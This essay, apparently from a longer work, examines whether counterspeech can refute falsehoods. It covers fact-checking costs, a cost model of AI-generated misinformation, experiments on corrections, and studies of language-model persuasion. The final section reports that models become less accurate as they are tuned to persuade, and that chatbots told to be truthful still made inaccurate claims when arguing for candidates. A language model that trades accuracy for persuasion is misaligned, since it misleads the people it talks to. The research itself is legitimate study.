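The word "marketplace" suggests that competition improves ideas as it improves goods. In *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996), the philosopher Alvin Goldman and the economist James Cox concluded that economic theory does not support the claim that people will hold more true beliefs in total if market forces alone regulate speech, without rules from the government or from private bodies outside the market.

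One reason is that even a perfectly competitive market does not maximise truth. It supplies what people will pay for, so if readers prefer a flattering rumour to a dull correction, publishers will sell them the rumour. In real markets, buyers may also be unable to tell whether information is true even after they have it. Unlike someone who buys a bad umbrella and finds out the next time it rains, someone who reads a false account of a distant war may never learn that it was false.

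Goldman and Cox doubted that the unravelling argument applies widely, because it requires information that people can verify and lies that someone can punish. They also cited evidence that erratum notices in physics journals do little to stop the original mistake from spreading. Physicists have strong professional reasons to use the right figure and are trained to check, so this is discouraging for corrections aimed at the general public.

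A good refutation helps everyone who might have believed the false claim, but most of them will never pay the person who wrote it. Someone who spreads a profitable falsehood, by contrast, usually collects the profit. Economists call something that benefits people whether or not they pay for it a public good, and markets tend to supply too little of it.

None of this shows that a government would do better, and Goldman and Cox had doubts about the state much like those of the justices in *Alvarez*. They compared the free market with an adversarial system. A court, the obvious example, has opposing parties who are both present and a judge who can exclude evidence likely to mislead the jury. It is much closer than a social media feed to what Milgrom and Roberts described.

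### Why refutation costs more

The production-refutation asymmetry is popularly known as Brandolini's law, after the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini. According to *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, he formulated it in January 2013, after reading the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and then watching the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi and a journalist attack each other on a talk show. It became popular the following year, when someone posted a photograph of his conference slide on Twitter. Brandolini's version says that refuting nonsense takes about ten times as much energy as producing it. Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law* suggests the safer claim that nonsense "often takes more energy to refute than to create".

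Some false claims are as easy to refute as to make. If someone says the town hall burned down this morning, anyone nearby can check by looking. Claims about things that few people can see for themselves are harder to refute, and the extra effort comes from several sources.

A fact-checker has to search for evidence, while the person making the claim can skip that step. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, interviewed 19 teams around the world for *The challenges of online fact checking* (2020). Africa Check's office in Senegal said that finding the source of a claim is "50% of the work". Finding the source is sometimes impossible, because much of what checkers see starts in private WhatsApp messages. Whoever holds the evidence against a claim may also be slow to release it. Checkers in Brazil said that public agencies had begun to answer requests late or incompletely.

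Many refutations also require proving a negative. Suppose a post says that a candidate was once convicted of fraud. If that were true, a single court record would be enough to support it, but to refute it if it were false, a checker would have to search the records of every court that could have convicted the candidate, and an incomplete search leaves room for doubt. Vague claims are even harder to refute, because their authors can always say that the checker looked in the wrong county.

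Finally, a checker has to be credible, because getting one story wrong gives readers a reason to doubt the rest. Checkers therefore take steps that can look excessive for a single post. Most of the teams that Full Fact interviewed thought it important to contact the person who made the claim, even though this delays publication. Some used up to six layers of editing, and one required at least four editors to approve a draft. An editor at Factnameh, which checks claims about Iran, sometimes reads a draft as if determined to find fault with it.

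### What a fact-check takes

Nobody seems to have timed a representative sample of refutations, but figures from newsrooms give a rough idea of the work involved. The journalism site Nieman Lab (2017) reported that PolitiFact's staff of seven checked one or two fake stories a day for Facebook while also checking the White House. Each story would have taken three and a half to seven working days of one person's time if the staff had done nothing else, so the true figure is lower. A PolitiFact editor said that even a popular story might wait a few days. Wisconsin Watch, a local newsroom, spends eight to 12 hours verifying each of its own reports before publication. This is probably easier than refuting someone else's story, because the reporter can hand over the notes.

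Facebook paid about $800 for each fact-checking article in the United States and around a quarter of that in developing countries, according to people who described the contracts to the BBC in a report carried by MyJoyOnline. It usually stopped paying an agency after 40 articles in a month. Nieman Lab later reported that Full Fact earned $171,800 from Facebook for 96 investigations in six months of 2019, or about $1,790 each. The French newspaper *Libération* earned $245,000 for 290 investigations in 2018, or about $845 each. These figures are payments, and the work itself may have cost more or less.

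Facebook, the largest buyer of fact-checks, seems to have paid for few of them. A generous estimate by Nieman Lab put its American spending on fact-checking at $2 million in 2019. At $800 an article, that would buy 2,500 articles a year, or about seven a day for the whole country. The number of fact-checking organisations has also stopped growing. Reporters' Lab (2025) counted 110 fact-checking projects in 2014 and 453 by the end of 2022, then found a slight decline in 2025.

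Influence campaigns do not publish comparable accounts, so any figure for what a false claim costs is partly a guess.

### A simple cost model

Suppose the people who spread false claims have a budget *F* and spend *f* on each new claim. They can make *F/f* claims. The people who refute them have a budget *R* and spend *r* on each refutation, so they can write *R/r*. The share of claims they can answer, up to a maximum of 100%, is

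(*R/r*) ÷ (*F/f*) = (*R/F*) × (*f/r*).

Only the ratios matter. With equal budgets, the share is *f/r*, and Brandolini's factor of ten would give 10%.

Suppose each side has $100,000 and a human writer charges $40 to invent a plausible claim. Both figures are illustrative. A refutation costs $800, the price Facebook paid in the United States. One side can buy 2,500 claims, and the other can refute 125 of them, or 5%.

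AI makes the writing itself almost free. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a September summary of research at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five standard tests of AI systems fell about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, $0.0004. A short false post is unlikely to cost much more than that.

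Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which prices for a given level of performance fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, and another that found declines of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold on two mathematics tests. Roodman and Bye also found that two years after a model first reaches a given score, the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year. But even at 3.23-fold a year, the price would fall more than 30-fold in three years.

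A campaign still needs accounts and someone to supervise it, so suppose a false claim made with AI costs 40 cents in total (again an invented figure). The table shows how the share of false claims that are answered changes under different assumptions about refutation.

| Case | Cost of a false claim | Cost of a refutation | False claims | Refutations | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on both sides | $40 | $800 | 2,500 | 125 | 5% |
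| AI only for false claims | $0.40 | $800 | 250,000 | 125 | 0.05% |
| AI on both sides, both costs fall 100-fold | $0.40 | $8 | 250,000 | 12,500 | 5% |
| AI on both sides, but each refutation needs $100 of human work | $0.40 | $100 | 250,000 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| AI on both sides, refutation fully automatic | $0.40 | $0.40 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 100% |

When only the false side uses AI, almost none of its claims are answered. If the costs of lying and refuting fall by the same factor, the share answered returns to 5%, but the number of unanswered claims rises from 2,375 to 237,500. Refuters can answer a larger share than that only if their costs fall by a larger factor than the liars' costs do.

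The fourth case is probably the most realistic for a refutation that a news organisation would publish under its own name. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) describes Qraft, a system in which several AI agents write and revise a fact-checking article, and reports that professional fact-checkers generally don't trust AI to do the whole job. Models have improved a great deal since then, but when Epoch AI tested six of them in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it sets for employees. Those tasks were not fact-checks, so the results are only loosely comparable.

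As long as some human work remains, cheaper AI will not change the result much. The text accounts for about a tenth of a percent of the 40 cents, and the $100 is all labour. The falling prices Epoch reports explain how the costs got this low, but the ratio now depends on what accounts and human judgement cost.

The model covers only the supply condition, not reach, effect or durability, and it leaves out the share of misled people a correction must reach to do any good. It also leaves out time, which favours the refuters if a popular rumour goes unanswered for several days. Other omissions favour the liars. The model counts distinct claims, but people often repeat old ones, and a single refutation can answer every copy. It also doesn't account for people who stop lying because they expect to be exposed. The assumption of equal budgets is a guess, and if refutation is a public good, the refuters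 will often have less money.

### If both costs collapse

In the last row of the table, software can answer every false claim for as little as it costs to make one. Supply would then no longer be a problem, and the remaining limits would have little to do with the cost of writing.

Attention is one of them. Suppose a reader sees ten of the false claims and ten of the refutations, picked at random. In the first row, where people do the writing, each refutation has a 10 in 2,500 chance of answering a claim the reader saw, so about one reader in 25 sees a matching answer. In the last row, the chance is 10 in 250,000, and about one reader in 2,500 sees a matching answer. Every claim now has an answer, but readers are a hundred times less likely to see the one they need. To be useful, cheap refutations have to appear next to the claims they answer or be given to readers who ask about those claims.

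Limited attention also works against the liars. A reader who had time for ten false claims before still has time for only ten, so most of the 250,000 will have almost no audience. If 1% of the claims get 90% of the views, the 1,000 refutations in the fourth row could cover 36% of all views while answering only 0.4% of the claims. That assumes the refuters can tell early which claims will become popular. Full Fact warns that focusing on popular posts misses claims that appear in many places with little engagement in each, and a campaign that can produce text for free can easily spread its claims this way.

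Getting readers to trust a refutation is harder. If anyone can generate a convincing refutation, liars can generate refutations of true claims, and readers again have two engineer's reports and no way to tell which is genuine. The low price of refutation doesn't cause this problem by itself. In Vaccari's model, telling the truth always costs nothing, and reports are informative because lying has a cost. A 40-cent fact-check can be as informative as an $800 one if its publisher would suffer for getting it wrong, or if readers can trace it to evidence that is hard to forge.

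Some claims also concern facts that no one has yet checked. A model can compare a rumour with everything already on record, but if nobody has inspected a bridge, the model has no inspection grade to report. An AI agent can request public records within seconds, but the agency may still take a month to reply. Some governments deliberately obstruct the search for facts. In Tanzania, the authorities barred fact-checkers from collecting their own data, and the regional organisation PesaCheck told Full Fact that it had to move away from checking claims about public finance. Making fact-checks easier to write would not have helped PesaCheck, because it lacked permission to collect the data.

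## Experiments on corrections written by people

After someone pays for and publishes a refutation, it still has to change what readers believe. Psychologists and political scientists were testing whether corrections do this long before chatbots could write them.

In the fullest version of the experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to three groups. One group reads a false claim, another reads the claim and then a correction, and a control group reads neither. Suppose the groups then rate their belief in the claim at 70, 50 and 30 out of 100. The correction has lowered belief by 20 points, half of the 40 points the claim added. Researchers call this reduction the correction effect. The corrected group still believes the claim 20 points more than the control group does, and researchers call this difference persistence.

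As in most persuasion experiments, the participants are asked or paid to read the message, so the results are evidence about the effect and durability conditions but not about supply or reach.

### The backfire effect

For much of the 2010s, many people believed that correcting a political falsehood makes its believers hold it more firmly. The idea came largely from *When Corrections Fail* (2010), by the political scientists Nyhan and Reifler. In autumn 2005, they gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news article about the Iraq war. It quoted President George W. Bush on the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some copies then described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active programme to make them.

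Among conservatives, 32% of those who read the article without the correction agreed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the invasion, compared with 64% of those who read it with the correction. For everyone else, the correction lowered agreement from 22% to 13%. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people argue in their heads against unwelcome facts and can end up with more reasons for their old view.

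The sample included only 33 conservatives, split between the two versions, so a few different answers would have changed the percentages a lot. Nyhan and Reifler tested the weapons claim again in spring 2006, with a simpler article and question, and this time the correction worked on conservatives. They couldn't say why, but support for the war may have come to depend less on the weapons, or the new wording may have mattered.

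*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) reported a much larger search for the backfire effect, with five experiments covering more than 10,100 people and 52 political issues. No correction backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. An early draft, which Poynter (2016) described, covered 36 issues and found one backfire, on the Iraqi weapons, but it disappeared when the researchers worded the correction more simply.

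Nyhan has since revised his account, and in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021) he calls backfire effects extremely rare in practice. He points out that only two of his and Reifler's five experiments found one, and that journalists treated the result as a general law. Legal scholars did too. Grosshanten's conclusion that counterspeech is seldom effective, for example, depends partly on the result.

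Corrections may still backfire when people distrust the source. Prike and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, gave some participants a correction without first showing them the false claim. When participants had reason to be sceptical of the source, their written answers relied more on the falsehood. One participant reasoned that if "they" said a sports arena had not caused the government's deficit, it probably had. But the same people's ratings showed no backfire, so the result may depend on how researchers measure belief.

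An average can also hide people who believe a false story more after reading a correction. In *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers' false beliefs?* (2026), a study of young people in China, 41.4% of participants moved towards disbelief after reading a fact-check of one false story, 44.5% did not move, and 14.1% moved towards belief. Some of that 14.1% is probably noise, since people often answer the same question differently when asked twice.

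### How much the average correction achieves

A meta-analysis averages the effects found in many experiments. The averages below are in standard deviations. The last column converts them to points on a 100-point scale, assuming a standard deviation of 25 points.

| Meta-analysis | Subject | Participants | Average effect | In points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2017 | Misinformation in general | 6,878 | 1.14 to 1.33 | 29 to 33 |
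| Walter and colleagues, 2020 | Politics | 20,963 | 0.29 | 7 |
| Chan and Albarracín, 2023, as later corrected | Science | 60,861 in the first version | 0.39 | 10 |
| Stasielowicz, reported in 2026 | Conspiracy beliefs | About 28,000 | 0.16 | 4 |

The largest figures come from *Debunking*, a meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues (2017). Much of the early research used invented stories, and a belief formed ten minutes ago is probably easier to correct than one held for years. Even so, *Debunking* found that false beliefs persisted substantially after correction, with effects of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations.

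*Fact-Checking* (Walter and colleagues, 2020) found a smaller average effect, 0.29, for corrections of real political claims. The effect was weaker when the fact-check concerned a campaign statement, refuted only part of a claim or used a "truth scale", a graphic that rates how true a claim is. It became negligible as experiments more closely resembled how people encounter fact-checks in ordinary life.

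The psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz combined studies of several kinds of intervention against conspiracy beliefs, including correction. Dolan (2026) reports in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best* that fact-checking and alternative explanations were among the more successful methods, though results varied widely.

The figure for science misinformation has caused the most argument. Chan and Albarracín (2023), in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, concluded that attempts to debunk such misinformation did not succeed on average. The average effect was 0.19, not statistically distinguishable from zero, and it fell to 0.11 after they corrected some coding errors.

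Neither number measures what a correction achieves. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that the average combined correction effects, counted as positive, with persistence, counted as negative. In the three-group example above, +20 and −20 would average to zero, although the correction had undone half the damage. Simmons (2025) separated the two in *Meaningless Means #4* and found a correction effect of 0.48 and persistence of 0.39.

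In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) used a different statistical model and put the correction effect at 0.39. They defended the combined figure as a measure of whether a correction removes more of a falsehood than it leaves behind, and said they had never claimed that corrections have no effect. They also combined the numbers because only 28% of the experiments had measured both. Both sides therefore agree that the average correction of a scientific falsehood reduces belief in it but leaves much of that belief in place.

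The true effect may be smaller than 0.39. Chan and Albarracín found signs that researchers leave experiments with ineffective corrections unpublished, which would inflate the average. Simmons advises people not to cite any of these averages, including his own, because the experiments differ too much to combine. The spread in the table gives him some support. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size, and a single figure would mislead a judge or a legislator.

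### Why corrected claims keep their influence

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published the classic experiment on the persistence of false information after a correction in 1994. Participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been stored in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. They then answered questions about the fire, such as what could have caused the explosions. Many still mentioned the paint or the gas, even though they could remember the correction. They did so less often when the reports supplied evidence of another cause, arson.

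Psychologists call this the continued influence effect and have two main explanations for it. One is that people build a mental account of an event in which each part explains another. Removing the paint and gas from that account leaves the fire without a cause, and people tend to prefer a wrong explanation to none. The other is that both the claim and the correction stay in memory, but a question about the fire brings back only the claim. The two can operate together, and van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) accept both in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association.

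If a gap in the account is part of the problem, a correction should fill it. A county clerk who writes only that voting has not moved to the library leaves people wondering where the rumour came from. If the library was used two years ago while the school was under repair, she might do better to explain that. The consensus statement also concludes that debunking works best when it explains in detail why a claim is wrong. Such corrections take more research, which adds to the work of refuting a claim.

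### How quickly corrections fade

Chae, Groeling and Song (2026), in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, followed a total of 6,983 participants over time in two experiments. Fact-checks improved beliefs immediately, but most of the improvement disappeared within two weeks.

Some earlier results were more encouraging. *Fact-checking works* (2024) cites 28 experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom in which effects lasted more than two weeks. It is a summary by Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organisation with an obvious interest in the answer. The findings may be compatible, because an effect can lose most of its size and still be detectable. The consensus statement also mentions a study in which debunking remained partly effective for up to two years, but says that few studies measure long-term effects.

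Researchers disagree somewhat about why corrections fade. The consensus statement says people mainly forget the correction, or forget that its source was credible. Yonsei University's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), which describes the work by Chae and colleagues, says people may still know the truth but no longer think of it when they need it. In their second experiment, simple reminders about accuracy made the corrections last significantly longer.

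Outside the laboratory, a correction also has to compete with people who keep repeating the false claim. Nyhan's example is the myth that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. In April 2011 Obama released his full birth certificate, a more conclusive refutation than most public figures can offer against a rumour. More Americans then accepted that he was born in the country, but by 2012 belief in the myth had returned to its earlier level.

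How much fading matters depends on the lie. Someone who reads on Sunday that the polling place hasn't moved only needs to remember it until Tuesday. A false story about a candidate's record may circulate for months, and if a correction's effect lasts two weeks, fact-checkers would need to publish it about five times to cover a ten-week campaign. Repeating it takes little new research, but readers have to notice it each time.

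### Repetition

Repetition also helps liars, because people judge a statement they have seen before as more likely to be true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. A familiar statement feels right, and people who are not thinking hard take that feeling as a sign of truth. The consensus statement reports that the effect occurs at all ages, even for claims that contradict what a person already knows, and that the first few exposures increase belief the most. ACT Climate Labs' *Repetition breeds credibility*, written by a campaign group, cites an Australian study in which a single repetition made climate claims more acceptable even to people who sided with climate science and recognised that the claims contradicted their views.

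This weakens one advantage that refuters seemed to have, which is that a single refutation can answer every copy of a false claim. A reader who saw the refutation once may encounter the claim ten more times, and the claim becomes more familiar while the memory of the refutation fades.

A correction usually has to mention the claim it corrects, so researchers worried that corrections might spread falsehoods by making them familiar. Many advised writers not to repeat the myth. Ecker and colleagues (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, found little evidence that corrections spread falsehoods this way. The only clear demonstration they could find was an unpublished study of a flyer on flu vaccine myths. The consensus statement now advises writers to repeat a falsehood only to correct it, to keep it brief and less prominent than the truth, and to repeat the correction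 often.

### Warnings in advance

Prebunking means preparing people for a falsehood before they encounter it. In the most common method, inoculation, people receive a warning that someone may try to mislead them, along with a refutation of a weakened version of the argument. Some prebunking deals with a particular claim. Some teaches people to recognise techniques such as emotional manipulation, so it can help against claims nobody has made yet. This might save some of the work of refuting falsehoods one at a time.

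The effects of prebunking fade too. According to the consensus statement, they last at least a week, and three months or more if people receive brief reminders. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026), a field study on Instagram, reported effects that lasted five months. Users who had seen the material were also more likely to click a link to learn more. This is better evidence about ordinary life than a survey can provide, because people could scroll past the material.

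Direct comparisons don't show that prevention always works better than correction. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), people relied about equally on misinformation written by AI and by humans. Warning them in advance about AI as a source did not significantly reduce their reliance on AI-written misinformation, but debunking it afterwards did. *Combating misinformation*, a much larger trial with 33,233 Americans, compared nine interventions using the same set-up and headlines. A wide variety of them helped people tell true headlines from false or misleading ones, both when judging accuracy and when deciding what to share.

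That ability to distinguish is the right thing to measure, because a warning can lower belief in falsehoods by making people doubt everything. If nine out of ten stories a reader sees are true, and a warning lowers her belief in every story by five points, she becomes warier of nine accurate stories as well as the false one. Littau feared this general loss of trust.

People already tend to doubt true news more than they believe false news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined data from 194,438 participants in 40 countries. On average, people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. But they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more to gain from helping people accept true news than from making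 them more suspicious of false news.

The harm from warnings is harder to establish. The consensus statement reports that some prebunking slightly lowers trust in real but ambiguous news, while a recent meta-analysis found that inoculation improves people's overall ability to tell true from false. The statement adds that the experiments themselves may cause some of the scepticism, because participants who see mostly false headlines reasonably become suspicious. Telling people how well they judged each headline can also counteract the scepticism.

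### The same rhetoric with true and false claims

An experiment on climate change suggests that arguing more forcefully to reduce doubt about true claims can go wrong. In *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, Nohlen and colleagues (2026) showed true and false statements to 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland. Some statements were plain, and others used one of seven persuasion techniques, such as loaded language or an appeal to authority.

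*Some persuasion techniques make misinformation more persuasive but backfire for true information*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that on average the techniques reduced agreement with true claims and had no significant effect on false ones. Two of them raised agreement with false claims but not with true ones. One was an appeal to authority, which began "Renowned climate scientists are confident in their assessment". The other was black-and-white reasoning, in which readers were told that there were only two options. Name-calling reduced agreement with both true and false claims.

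Even with the techniques, participants agreed more with true claims than with false ones. But most of them already knew something about the subject, and 92% accepted that climate change is happening. True claims may therefore have had little room to gain, while attributing a false claim to renowned scientists may have given readers a new reason to believe it. This explanation is a guess, since the experiment did not test why the techniques affected true and false claims differently. It also used short, standard phrases on a single topic. Still, if truth had an advantage, the same rhetoric should help true claims more than false ones, and the experiment found no sign of that.

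### Beliefs, opinions and votes

A correction can succeed without changing how people vote. During the 2016 presidential campaign, Nyhan, Reifler, Porter and Wood tested corrections of claims by Donald Trump, including one about crime. Nyhan recounts that this correction made people's beliefs about crime more accurate whichever candidate they supported, but did not measurably change their opinion of Trump.

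People can accept a fact without changing their opinion. They may blame someone else for it, or doubt the source even as their answers become more accurate. They may never have based the opinion on the false claim. Someone who supports a candidate because of his tax policy has little reason to switch when a crime statistic is corrected.

The Trump correction helped if the aim is an accurately informed public, but not if the aim is for voters to punish politicians who lie. Xavier Alvarez lost his reputation when people exposed him, but a candidate whose supporters accept the correction and stay loyal has much less to fear from lying.

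Lies have a similar limit. The consensus statement finds that misinformation has very large effects on beliefs, considerably smaller effects on attitudes, and small average effects on what people intend to do. A correction that only changes beliefs may therefore undo much of the lie's effect. The polling-place rumour is different, because a voter who believes it goes to the wrong building whatever she thinks of the candidates.

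### People who never see the correction

Despite the fairly encouraging experiments, many false beliefs last for years. In a 2015 poll that Nyhan cites, 42% of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. He thinks such beliefs last mainly because the effects of corrections fade, political leaders keep repeating the claims, and the people who most need a correction seldom see it.

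He cites a study of web browsing before the 2016 election. More than half of the Americans who visited an untrustworthy website never visited any of the main national fact-checking sites. Of those who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy site, only 3% also read the fact-check. Some of the others may have heard the correction from a friend or on television. Platforms have since tried attaching corrections, including notes written by volunteers, directly to posts.

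If the clerk's answer to the polling-place rumour reached 3% of the 3,000 misled voters, instead of the 40% assumed earlier, it would reach 90 people. The other 2,910 would still be misled, even if the correction convinced everyone who read it and its effect never faded.

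## Experiments on how strongly language models persuade

The corrections in most of those experiments were short texts that were the same for every reader, whereas a chatbot can argue back. Whether more speech can correct false speech may therefore depend on how much a conversation with a chatbot changes people's minds, and on whether a person arguing the other side could change them as much.

### Early results

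In the first few years of research, models seemed to persuade about as well as people. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared models directly with human persuaders. On average the models did better by 0.02 standard deviations, or half a point by the conversion used earlier, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

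The studies' results varied, and about three quarters of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. In seven of the 12 comparisons, the model wrote a single message, and five of those used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, OpenAI models that were already old. The other five were live conversations with newer models. Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, format and topic together explained about 82% of the variation. But none of the three was statistically significant individually, and a formula with several factors can fit 12 results closely by chance. Their search for studies ended in May 2025. The meta-analysis gives a reason to suspect that newer models do better in conversation, but testing this took larger experiments.

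### What makes a model more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models set up to change their minds. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

The study, published in *Science*, varied several things about the model and its instructions.

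| Change | Points of persuasion added |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A reward model added to open models | 2.3 |
| A reward model added to leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to argue from facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
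| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

Model size mattered less than many people had feared. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, an earlier experiment with 25,982 American adults and 24 models, found that each increase in size added less persuasiveness than the one before. In conversation the gains from size were steadier, but a tenfold increase in computing power still added less than half the difference in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o. The two versions were thought to be about the same size, so the difference probably came from post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text.

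Hackenburg and colleagues also did their own post-training. They trained a second model, called a reward model, on past conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most. At each turn the main model generated at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open version of Llama, Meta's language model, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so someone who wants a persuasive machine can have one without a leading developer's product or its safeguards.

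Of the eight persuasion strategies tested, telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques that human campaigners favour did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences and listens without judging.

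Personalisation, the most discussed danger, added very little to persuasion. Models received participants' initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions their age, party and other details, but no method added more than a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. By contrast, an earlier debate experiment, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), found that GPT-4 had a clear advantage over human opponents when it knew personal details about the person it was debating. That comparison involved only about 300 people, so the larger study is better evidence about the average effect. Personal details may add little because a model in conversation can already adapt to what someone has just written.

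If a generic argument persuades almost as well as one tailored to each voter, falsehoods are somewhat easier to refute, because one good answer will be relevant to most of the people who heard the argument. A fact-checker would hardly know which lie to answer if a campaign had to tell each voter a different one to succeed.

### More claims, less accuracy

The more persuasive settings also tended to produce more information. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across settings.

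A model with web search graded 466,769 of the claims for accuracy, and its grades agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But the settings that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March GPT-4o was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August version, though it was more persuasive.

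One possible explanation is that falsehoods persuade better; another is that a model trying to make 25 claims in nine minutes runs out of good ones and starts to invent or exaggerate. Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conversations, too, inaccurate claims added no persuasive effect once the total number of claims was taken into account. Models don't seem to need to lie to persuade, but listeners don't seem to penalize them for lying either. In Vaccari's model of rival senders, reports are informative because senders are penalized for exaggerating, but the persuader here faced no penalty.

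In an experiment published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested how well chatbots could persuade voters about candidates for office. According to The Spokesman-Review, voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talked with chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard a lot about both candidates. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the effects were still several times larger than those of typical political advertisements.

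In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know". The researchers used an AI tool to check the claims, so some of the difference could come from the tool if it was trained on similar material.

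### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares the newer models with people who are good at persuasion, which the studies above do not. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In three of the experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text message with either a person or a leading model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, without knowing which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

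The best human persuaders could win £1,000, and most of the human persuaders also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how close their results came to the AI's. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the ten policy questions.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
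|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 crowd workers | 87 | 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the questions | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

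The AI moved people about 13 points on average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on which group that person came from. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and none exceeded the AI's average.

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages, with 54% more checkable claims. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 points after it. But their own improvement was only about a point, which could have been chance.

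### Throughput

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. The AI and the debaters therefore differed in throughput, the amount of relevant text and information a persuader delivers per unit of time. Over six replies, the AI would deliver about 1,760 words and a debater about 320. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, the AI's average reply takes over a minute to read and a debater's takes about 14 seconds.

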